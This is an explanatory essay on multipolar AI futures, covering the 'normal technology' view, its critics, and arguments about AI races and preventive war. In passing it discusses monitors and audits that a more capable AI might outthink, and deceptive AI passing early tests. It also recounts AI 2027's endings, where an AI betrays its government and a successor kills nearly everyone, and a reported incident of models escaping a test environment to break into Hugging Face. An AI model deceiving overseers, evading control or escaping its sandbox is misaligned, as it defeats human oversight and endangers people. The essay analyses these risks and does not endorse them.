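The theory of gradual disempowerment assumes that AI will eventually do nearly all human work. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think a change on that scale would take decades and that people would stay in charge throughout. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, whose effects were large but slow to arrive. They describe what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, so their scenario has many developers and far more deployers. It is the mildest of the multipolar forecasts, with serious harms but only a modest risk of catastrophe.

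### Why AI would spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages that forecasts of AI often combine. Invention produces new methods. Innovation turns those methods into products. In diffusion, people and organisations take up the products and change how they work. In Narayanan's slides of the same title, published by the World Bank, the large language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps. A breakthrough can suddenly speed up invention without speeding up innovation or diffusion.

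Safety is one cause of delay. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical models. More complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. One tool for predicting sepsis took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It looked accurate in testing, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Learning from experience is also slower when mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed over two decades of driving, collecting data and making small improvements.

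Organisations take time to change even when nobody's safety is at stake. After Edison's first central power station opened, nearly 40 years passed before electricity visibly raised productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings, jobs and training around production lines. Early figures for AI fit this pattern. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If it saved a quarter of that time, labour productivity rose by less than 1 per cent.

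### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they think people can stop that capability from turning into power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools. If AI is another tool, it should be compared with people who use AI rather than people without it.

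"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI alone will clearly beat trained people in only a few fields, such as chess, where speed of calculation decides the result. It argues that in many other fields, chance limits how well anyone can do, and people are already close to that limit. It makes two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting political events or at persuading someone to act against their own interests.

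Narayanan and Kapoor, like Branwen, think competition would make it impractical for people to approve every action an AI takes. They would keep control through regular audits, monitors that call in a person when a system behaves oddly, and circuit breakers. They would also give each AI access only to what its task requires. More and more human jobs would consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

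Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason firms keep AI under human supervision, because AI that makes too many errors loses money. In Critch's production web, by contrast, firms outcompete their rivals by dropping supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect assume that uncaught mistakes cost a firm more than it gains by working faster without supervision.

### Five kinds of risk

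"AI as Normal Technology" gives developers and deployers the main responsibility for accidents, with regulation where the market gives them too little incentive. It allows for exceptions. For example, a company whose agent ran almost every consumer device could destroy data everywhere, and the company's later bankruptcy would not make up for the loss.

Narayanan and Kapoor see arms races, in which rivals deploy increasingly powerful AI with too little oversight, as an old problem with a known remedy. American mining companies, steamboat operators and meatpackers once skimped on safety because the harm fell on other people, and the races ended when regulators made the companies pay for it. Among self-driving companies, cautious Waymo has done best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its unit. The two think safety caused much of this difference, though a handful of companies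 is a small sample. Social media is their counterexample, since it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, and regulators have been slow to act.

"AI as Normal Technology" sees no obvious reason for countries to race, because a country that tolerates unsafe products suffers most of the resulting accidents itself. Nuclear power, unlike nuclear weapons, never started an arms race. But the paper does not analyze military AI, so it omits the rivalry that matters most in scenarios of war between states.

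Misuse is often hard to detect from the requests a model receives. A criminal and a marketing department might both ask it to collect facts about a company's staff and then write a persuasive email. The criminal combines these steps into a fraud outside the model, using other software. Training the model to refuse harmful requests would therefore block honest users or miss the criminal. Email filters and browser warnings, by contrast, work no matter who wrote the message. Similarly, someone planning a biological attack needs materials and equipment, so suppliers can screen orders.

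Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative danger, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. In one thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to do so. They argue that nobody would give a system that much authority before it had done smaller jobs well. They add that a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would soon be taken out of service. A deceptive AI could pass these early tests, as Christiano's influence-seekers do. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to detect it.

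Narayanan and Kapoor take systemic harms most seriously, such as inequality, surveillance, a weaker press and mass job losses in particular occupations. People cause these harms by using AI to pursue their own interests. The harms overlap somewhat with Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor think they are unlikely to threaten humanity's survival.

### Defences downstream

The main defences in this approach are downstream of the model, in the banks, laboratories and computer networks where an attack or failure would do damage. The general aim is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks from any source, such as the theft of a model or a sudden jump in hacking ability.

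The alternative is nonproliferation, which keeps powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would make society more fragile. If thousands of products run on one model, a single flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that had relied on keeping the model secret would have few other protections if the model leaked. Restrictions would also take tools away from people looking for faults in their own systems, while a determined state could still train a model for attacks. Concentrated control over AI is a danger in itself (see "The case that many developers make the world safer"). Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open models, though they help defenders, would make a superintelligent AI harder to contain.

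### When the premises fail

In this account, catastrophic risk stays low because AI spreads slowly, intelligence alone does not bring overwhelming power, and regulators can punish unsafe deployment. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, disputes all three premises to some degree.

Slow diffusion gives people time to correct mistakes. Suppose a regulator needs three years to notice a fault in a product, write a rule and enforce it. If the product spreads evenly over 30 years, a tenth of its eventual users have it by then, whereas if it spreads in two years, all of them have had it for at least a year.

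The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals may still lack a good AI tool for sepsis, but in one survey 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any institution deciding that they should. Another survey found that adoption among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Like the 40 per cent figure, these surveys count anyone who uses AI at all, so they reveal little about how much of the work it does. The AI Futures Project replies that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since an official could get a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in one session.

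Its more serious objection is that the labs, the government and the army are the only adopters that matter much in *AI 2027*. A lab can use its newest model the day it is ready. If AI then speeds up the lab's research enough, the danger arrives before the rest of the economy has changed, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories doesn't prevent it.

If AI can outthink people who have AI to help them, auditing and monitoring stop being reliable. The AI Futures Project compares these measures to ordinary computer security, which is good enough against common criminals but not against a foreign intelligence service. Spy agencies also check the loyalty of their own staff, and the equivalent for AI is alignment. Defensive AI would not help if it was misaligned too. The AI Futures Project also sees no reason why the best humans should be at the limit of possible skill. A teenager learns to drive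 in months, so self-driving cars may have needed two decades because AI learned inefficiently from data, and that efficiency could improve.

Without effective regulators, careful firms lose business to careless ones, and the forecast starts to resemble Critch's. The premise that early failures stop a system from gaining authority also looks doubtful. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. X took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions. Around the same time, its developer, xAI, was one of four companies that shared $800 million in US Defense Department contracts.

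The two groups nevertheless agree on a good deal. In November 2025 the magazine Asterisk published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kapoor and his co-authors on both sides accepted that until at least 2029 AI might still fail at routine tasks and be unfit for uses that demand high reliability, even if its economic effect rivalled the internet's. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems by itself, and that governments should require transparency and audits and prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly improving AI). The last point is a notable addition, since Narayanan and Kapoor had written in April that the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's impact. The two groups still disagreed about how much AI would transform the world in the coming decade.

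### Narayanan and Kapoor in 2026

In May 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted the normal-technology view of AI's economics but not of its risks. It pointed out that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption doesn't protect a hospital from hackers, even though it may protect a clerk's job. The argument that the risk of misuse is low therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how much governments invest in resilience.

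They were fairly pessimistic about that investment. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. Open-weight models are so close behind the best models that restricting the best ones would gain at most a few months. This is a good reason to start on defences at once, but their preferred policy depends on a capacity they think the government lacks.

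Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference, that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. This narrows the original essay's claim that its argument would apply even if progress in methods became arbitrarily fast. Narayanan still thinks no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

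By November the two were founding a research organisation, STABL, to study what slows AI's effects on society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a growing gap between capabilities on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended tasks. In their first test of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

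### The record on capability

In December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong analysis, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan examined Google's announcement in May that a team of agents had built an operating system from one prompt for $916.92. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google released neither the code nor the logs. Kapoor and Narayanan still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

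None of this refutes the normal-technology view, which is a theory about diffusion. After GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, some of them turned to that view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warned that they might have misunderstood it, because the thesis does not depend on whether one model impresses people. By the same reasoning, a proof of a famous conjecture is not evidence that hospitals or factories have changed. Proofs are also easy to check, so they fit the distinction that Kapoor and colleagues draw.

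Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, however, was about capability. They said AI would not meaningfully beat the best human teams, and recent results cast doubt on this. According to AFP, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, whereas in spring 2025 they had led by 20. AI has not yet meaningfully beaten the best human teams, but the gap has closed so fast that there is little reason to think people are near a natural limit on forecasting accuracy.

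Capability also matters directly if AI can speed up AI research, the exception Narayanan now allows. The rejected papers suggest that agents could not yet do this research alone. But agents could still speed it up a good deal while humans chose the questions, since much of the work is writing code and running experiments with measurable results.

### The record on diffusion

In Thompson's reading, the American economy in the spring of 2026 had average growth, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising employment and pay even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable to AI. This fits slow diffusion, although averages can hide changes in particular groups, such as the young workers discussed under "Gradual disempowerment". A rapid change inside a few labs would hardly appear in such figures.

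AI has spread very fast in some professions. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI by late November. Mathematicians can adopt a model without rebuilding a factory or asking a regulator, and they can check its answers. Programmers are in a similar position. Both cases suggest that adoption takes decades where it requires new buildings, rules or habits of cooperation, but perhaps only a year or two where one person can start using AI at a desk. AI research is also desk work, which favours the AI Futures Project's view of AI researchers, the adopters it cares about most.

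An incident in July tested the idea that danger comes mainly from deployment. During an internal security evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. No customer had deployed the models, so a rule covering only AI use in hospitals or banks would not have applied. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI reported the break-in to European regulators, and that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events. California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November, according to the Los Angeles Times. Narayanan and Kapoor expect penalties to make developers more careful, and a judgment against OpenAI could have that effect. But penalties come after the damage, so they are enough only when it is small enough to repair.

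## The case that many developers make the world safer

Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to be widely available mainly because this makes society more resilient, but they also worry about what a few people could do with sole control of it. For other advocates of a multipolar world, such as the computer scientist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam, that worry comes first. Naam's *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026) contrasts two ideas of a safe future. In the singleton future, the most trustworthy developers build one extremely powerful AI before anyone else does, so everybody's safety depends on how well they designed it. In the plural future, almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and safety comes from decentralised systems and people's ability to check one another.

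Naam expects accidents and malicious use in a future with many AI developers, as happened with the printing press and the internet. He still prefers that future because concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, whereas the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. History is good evidence about human rulers but weaker evidence about a technology that might let a small group kill millions. One reader replied that nobody would welcome a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

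In a November interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026), he said he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. His dispute with the AI Futures Project is therefore largely about facts. He also thinks a monopoly is avoidable, because language models lack the network effects that tie customers to an operating system, and switching between them can cost almost nothing.

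Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar case in October to John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026). He would rather see a trillion slightly superhuman AIs join society than one AI with an IQ of a trillion. Parekh summarises his reasoning as being that society is robust because many people cooperate and keep one another in check. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* that Altman had warned in August that fear of AI could itself concentrate power, because frightened people might trade away a lot of liberty for safety.

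However, one company could run all trillion AIs, and even if several companies ran them, access to computing power could be very unequal. In the same interview, abridged in Huxiu's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), Altman said that the most advanced users were pulling further ahead of the general public. He said OpenAI had spent about $10 million on computing for a single mathematical proof. If one company could spend ten times as much on computing as its competitor, he thought the result would be obvious.

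The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed three proposals for governing superintelligence with his staff in October. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) lists them as an international agency modelled on the one for atomic energy, a merger of the main labs, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop the rest. Altman opposed the single company and leaned towards the agency, but said OpenAI could not give up its competitive position in the meantime. If every lab reasons this way, their preference for a plural future does little to slow a race that one of them might win.

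Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a more developed plan, which he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. The aim is to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, preferably in forms that no central authority controls. The examples in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) include satellite internet, which keeps working when an attack cuts cables, and faster vaccine development.

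The three differ in emphasis, but their shared argument runs roughly like this:

1. Whoever has AI far better than everyone else's can dominate the world, and nobody can remove them if they turn out to be bad.
2. Nobody can be sure in advance that a leader, or the leader's AI, will be good and stay good.
3. If many people have comparable AI, they can resist a bad actor and repair the damage.
4. The harm that many actors do in such a world will be smaller, or easier to recover from, than the harm a bad monopoly would do.
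5. A world with many developers is therefore safer than a world with one.

Someone who wants a single well-governed project can agree that a monopoly is dangerous and still reject the claim that many developers make the world safer, because they expect some harms from many actors to be irreversible.

### Buterin's reply to "AI 2027"

Buterin applied this argument to *AI 2027* in a July 2025 essay, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted with his comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin accepts the story's timeline for the sake of argument but disputes its ending, in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He objects that the leading AI has almost godlike powers by then while everyone else's defences have hardly changed, even though the scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories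 by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and air filters in buildings.

These defences would not have to work perfectly. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a good chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it. On this view, the danger from a misaligned leader depends on the size of its lead, which policy can change. Buterin concludes that hostility to open-weight models and the wish to beat China both add to the risk. But he does not want to speed up the frontier. He thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and suggests a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

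Kokotajlo agreed that relying on one dominant AI and being generally hostile to open source were both dangerous. He mainly objected that the second-strongest AI has to be on humanity's side. If the best systems are all misaligned, they can fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop them. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to put a company further behind than that. Tom Davidson, another commenter, thought even a six-month lag might be acceptable, since an AI would also have to wait years for physical infrastructure before it could take over.

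Having more developers makes it more likely that at least one builds an aligned AI only if they don't all make the same mistake. If each of five developers has a 30 per cent chance of success and their chances are independent, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If they all use the same flawed methods, the chance stays near 30 per cent. A reader of Buterin's essay raised this problem, pointing out that even hundreds of companies would train on similar data in similar ways.

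### "AI 2040: Plan A"

A year later, Kokotajlo's own team, the AI Futures Project, proposed a future with dozens of leading companies. In its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. The team announced the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, but the scenario shows what the team expects to happen if governments adopt it.

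*AI 2027* ended in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and its team designed Plan A to avoid both. Even if a lab aligned its AI, a tiny group, or perhaps one person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. The team also expected the leading lab's advantage to be too small for it to slow down voluntarily. Plan A therefore removes that advantage by having developers publish their research, including training methods, so that companies in many countries can catch up and outsiders can look for dangerous practices. As *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains, publication should also expose hidden biases, which would make the secret loyalties in Forethought's coup scenario harder to build into an AI.

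Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how two countries that distrust each other could enforce the deal. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for data centres that use as much electricity as a city. The team estimates that this would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The chips go to licensed data centres that each side can inspect. Companies keep training models, but only up to a ceiling that both countries raise together.

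In the mid-2030s they pause AI development at about the level of the best human experts and use the systems they have to work on alignment. The team calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is one reason not to prolong the deal.

Plan A is much less permissive than Naam's plural future. It has many developers but one set of limits, and it would ban new advanced open-weight models. Critics also object that inspectors could read most of what people ask AI to do. This would give governments a powerful means of surveillance, even though the plan is meant to prevent concentrated power. The plan sets aside some computing for private use, but has no strong way to stop a government from ignoring that promise. Its authors answer that the alternatives are worse, because fewer companies and countries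 would have the best AI and the public would see less of how they used it. They added that the plan would still work without the ban on open-weight models.

The deal also has no settled procedure for deciding what to forbid. In the scenario, a practice becomes unacceptable when a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, considers it unsafe. One critic doubted that either country would sign without something like the World Trade Organization's process for settling disputes before members retaliate. A rule that suited Washington would probably not suit Beijing, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote. The authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better proposal, and thought that even a loose arrangement with open research would greatly improve on the present. They may be right about that, but they did not explain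 why two rivals would sign.

The question of procedure matters so much because of what happens when talks fail. Each side can destroy the other's computing power, an arrangement the team calls mutually assured compute destruction. American data centres would stand in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. Chinese data centres would stand in Canada under the same conditions. (For deterrence by sabotage without such a deal, see "The United States, China and the risk of preventive attack".)

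Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives reasons to doubt that either side would carry out its threat to destroy the other's data centres if the other broke the deal. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking first. Under the deal, the same fear would discourage China from punishing an American violation, because the United States would destroy China's data centres in return. China would also lose more. By 2040 it would have 20 per cent of the world's computing power and the United States 35 per cent, but if both sides destroyed everything built under the deal, China's share would fall to 8 per cent and the United States' would rise to 80 per cent.

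The longer the deal lasted, the more dangerous its collapse would be. Computing power would increase about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes runaway AI progress about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, progress that would once have taken a year might take two weeks; if it collapsed in 2040, less than a day. More companies and countries would also be able to start such runaway progress. Forethought supports the basic idea of a slowdown but leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly.

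### Misuse by many hands

The best-known version of the main objection to a plural world is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, from 2019. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless or useful, but a black ball is a technology that would destroy almost any civilisation that invented it. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities. If anyone had been able to make one at home from common materials, a few murderous people could have destroyed many cities. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and at global governance.

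The number of actors matters even if each is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If each of n independent actors has a yearly chance p of causing one, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each actor independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the yearly risk is about 1 per cent with ten actors and about 63 per cent with 1,000. Over ten years, the risk rises to 9.5 per cent with ten actors and almost 100 per cent with 1,000.

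Real actors vary in how dangerous they are, and their risks are not independent. Most people with a powerful model would never try to kill anyone, and good defences would lower the risk from all those who did. If defenders stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, 1,000 actors would be no more dangerous than ten without the defences. The formula also leaves out the danger of a monopoly. If a single leader had a 2 per cent chance each year of becoming a tyrant or losing control of its AI, ten independent developers with a combined annual risk of 1 per cent would be safer.

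The case against one developer seems stronger than the case for thousands of actors. Naam himself considers several competing closed developers much better than a single lab, with open-weight models as a further protection. A handful of rivals may provide most of the protection against monopoly, while the risk of misuse grows with each person who can use a dangerous model unsupervised. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the company can't cut them off for planning an attack, as it could if they used the model through its service.

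Bostrom's remedy includes surveillance thorough enough to stop a lone attacker in time. Buterin replies that this needs a dominant power, which a world of rivals does not have. He adds that a powerful AI could turn such a system against the people it protects. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo answers that societies hunt murderers because they cannot give everyone body armour, so whether to protect potential victims or pursue attackers depends on the threat.

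### Cyberattack

Defence looks most promising in computer security. An attacker needs only one flaw, but a program has a finite number of them, and its developer can look for them before release. Buterin expects that once good bug-finding tools are widely available, developers will remove nearly all the serious bugs from the most important software. Some will remain where people's intentions are hard to specify, or where a company prefers new features to security. Until those tools are widely available, an attacker who alone had an excellent one would have a large advantage.

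In October 2026, AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. This was an early test, as companies that relied on PHP had to repair their systems before attackers got in.

Altman told Collison that the first day went much better than he had feared, though he would not declare victory. Some companies took their services offline for an hour, used AI to scan and repair them, and reopened. OpenAI's models did some of this work, so Altman had a reason to describe it favourably.

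The outcome also depended partly on who looked first. Altman said the models had been able to find such flaws for some time, but people hadn't used them to check everything. Because open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones at hacking, defenders with access to closed models have a head start, which would disappear if everyone got the same model on the same day.

A developer could try to make an open-weight model less dangerous by leaving cyberattack material out of its training. But anyone with the weights could try to train the missing skills back in, and a rival might include the material in its own model. Leaving it out would also make the model less useful to defenders, since finding a flaw in order to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

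### Biology

Biological defence is harder because people can't download it. Buterin's proposals include better ventilation, ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air, sensors that detect an infection within hours, and ways to strengthen the immune system. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of four, early warning and quarantine by three, and stronger immunity by 1.5, which multiply to a factor of 18. Measles, among the most contagious diseases known, spreads from one person to about 15 others in a population without immunity. Cutting that by a factor of 18 would leave less than one new infection per case, so an outbreak would die out.

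The result depends on nearly everyone having the equipment. If only half of transmission took place in buildings with clean air, the air measures would cut transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of four, and the combined reduction from all measures would fall to a factor of about seven. Each case of measles would then cause about two more, so the disease would keep spreading. Defenders would need to refit most of the world's schools, offices and buses to stop an attacker who needs one laboratory. Buterin also accepts that these measures would not stop mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) or mosquito-sized killer drones.

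AI could make the equipment cheaper, but somebody still has to pay for it and install it before the attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted this would happen. He asked people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He added that even COVID-19 had not led to large investments in fast, preemptive defences.

In Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*, Altman also warns that open biological models could help people create pathogens, and that aligning AI would not be enough without defences across society. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest screening orders for biological materials. This would be quicker to introduce than new ventilation, but it fails if an attacker finds one supplier that does not check. When readers asked what would happen if Plan A allowed advanced open-weight models after all, one of its authors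 conceded that terrorists would probably engineer pandemics eventually, but hoped that defences would by then be good enough to prevent the worst.

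## The United States, China and the risk of preventive attack

In a world with many AI developers, the states that host them might fight each other over the technology, most likely through a preventive attack, a strike meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, distinguishes this from a pre-emptive attack, which is launched because the enemy is about to strike. Pre-emptive war may be legal, but preventive war usually is not. An attacker could target data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models themselves or the people who build them, using methods that range from missiles to hacking, bribery and assassination.

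### Why states fight when both would prefer a deal

War is destructive, so two states can in principle find a division of whatever they dispute that leaves both better off than a war would. The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why they sometimes fail to agree on one. One of his answers, which Robert Powell later developed, is that a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

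Suppose two states are competing for a stake worth 1, such as influence over a region. The first has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today, but its rival is about to make a breakthrough in AI that will cut that chance to 20 per cent. Each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the stake by fighting, whoever won. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 minus 0.1, or 0.4, to the first state. If it waits, the rival could expect 0.8 minus 0.1, or 0.7, from a war and will not settle for less. That leaves the first state with at most 0.3, so it does better by attacking now.

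Both would have preferred an even split, which gives each 0.5 instead of 0.4. The rival would gladly promise one, but after the breakthrough it can demand at least 0.7, and no court or police force can make it keep its promise.

If war costs each side 20 per cent, fighting now is worth only 0.3. The stronger rival could later expect 0.6 from a war, so it can afford to leave the first state as much as 0.4. The first state then waits, provided it expects to receive at least 0.3 of that. In general, no bargain can prevent an attack if:

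p₁ − p₂ > c₁ + c₂

Here p₁ is the declining state's chance of winning today, p₂ its chance after the shift, and c₁ and c₂ the two sides' losses from war as shares of the stake. The shift has to exceed the combined losses. In the example, the shift is 30 percentage points, which is more than 20 but less than 40.

The model assumes that both sides know the odds, that a war settles the dispute permanently, and that an attack would come in time to stop the breakthrough. It also assumes that the rising state cannot concede enough now to make up for what the declining state will lose. The speed of the shift matters a great deal because a fast takeoff makes the declining state face the whole loss in one decision. If the same 30-point shift takes ten years, that state loses only about three points by waiting another year, and it has time to negotiate.

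Disagreement about the odds of winning can cause war even without any shift in power. Suppose two states each think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the stake's value by fighting. Each then expects war to yield 60 per cent of that value, and no division of the stake can give both of them that much. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think AI makes such disagreements more likely, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way states count missiles by satellite. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already got into its systems.

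Nuclear weapons greatly increase the losses each side would suffer in a war. If each side would lose the equivalent of half the stake or more, their combined losses would be at least 100 per cent of the stake, and no shift in power can exceed that. For a preventive war between nuclear powers to make sense, leaders would have to believe that the fighting would stay limited, or that AI would soon take away their ability to retaliate.

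A state loses much less by attempting covert sabotage than by going to war. Suppose a cyberattack loses the attacker 2 per cent of the stake, and the two states otherwise divide the stake according to their chances of winning. If the attack succeeds, the attacker keeps a 50 per cent share, and if it fails, the attacker is left with 20 per cent. The attack is then worth trying if it has more than about a 7 per cent chance of success. Mueller likewise argues that defences that make an attack unlikely to succeed do little to deter it if the attacker loses almost nothing by trying.

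### The rivalry in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* describes nearly every step towards such a conflict, but no war. In the story, American export controls have left China with about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. In mid-2026 China merges its companies' research under one developer, DeepCent, and begins to concentrate new chips at a guarded site beside a nuclear power station. In February 2027 Chinese agents steal the weights (trained parameters) of OpenBrain's model Agent-2. The President responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has cut the site's computers off from outside networks. Both countries move forces towards Taiwan.

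The theft keeps China close behind, but OpenBrain stays ahead because it has more computing power to improve its models. As the American lead becomes more valuable, officials in Washington draw up plans to strike Chinese data centres, and Chinese hawks talk of taking Taiwan.

In the ending where the race continues, AI advisers on both sides use the rivalry to justify a huge build-up of robots and weapons. They then negotiate a peace that puts a jointly designed successor in charge, which later kills nearly everyone. In the ending where OpenBrain slows down, the American AI obeys its overseers, but DeepCent's Chinese AI does not. It secretly betrays its government during the treaty talks in return for resources in space. Around 2030 it sabotages the Communist Party's attempt to suppress protests, and the government falls.

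Each ending solves the problem of broken promises by having AI arrange or enforce the treaty. Rendall and colleagues also mention that advanced AI might let states make commitments they could not later escape. But a treaty enforced by AI is only as reliable as that AI's alignment, and in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, at least one government cannot tell whose side its own negotiator is on.

### Could AI overturn nuclear deterrence?

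Fearon, whose model explains why a large shift in power can cause war, doubts that AI would produce such a shift between nuclear states. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, he points out that the United States cannot safely invade North Korea, despite having a far larger economy and thousands more warheads. He writes that war between great powers used to be like a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, but that nuclear weapons have made it more like an auction, in which the side that cares more can bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. This would still be true if AI made a country's economy ten times larger.

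To defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of the rival's nuclear forces or an almost perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at the same time, and it would involve thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together. The defender could add decoys or move submarines into lakes. A missile shield would have to stop weapons that change course at random, and an enemy could smuggle bombs past it. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defences.

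Two guests on a podcast hosted by Luisa Rodriguez also argued that even a 95 per cent effective first strike would not change the basic gamble. Such a strike on an arsenal of 600 warheads would leave 30. They were less confident that this would hold in a very fast takeoff, which might give the other side too little time to adapt its forces.

Fearon's case is strong on attacks against a nuclear power's homeland but weaker on Taiwan, where he accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an invasion. He also has no answer to an AI that could manipulate a country's leaders, beyond saying that nuclear weapons might then be among the smaller problems. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable.

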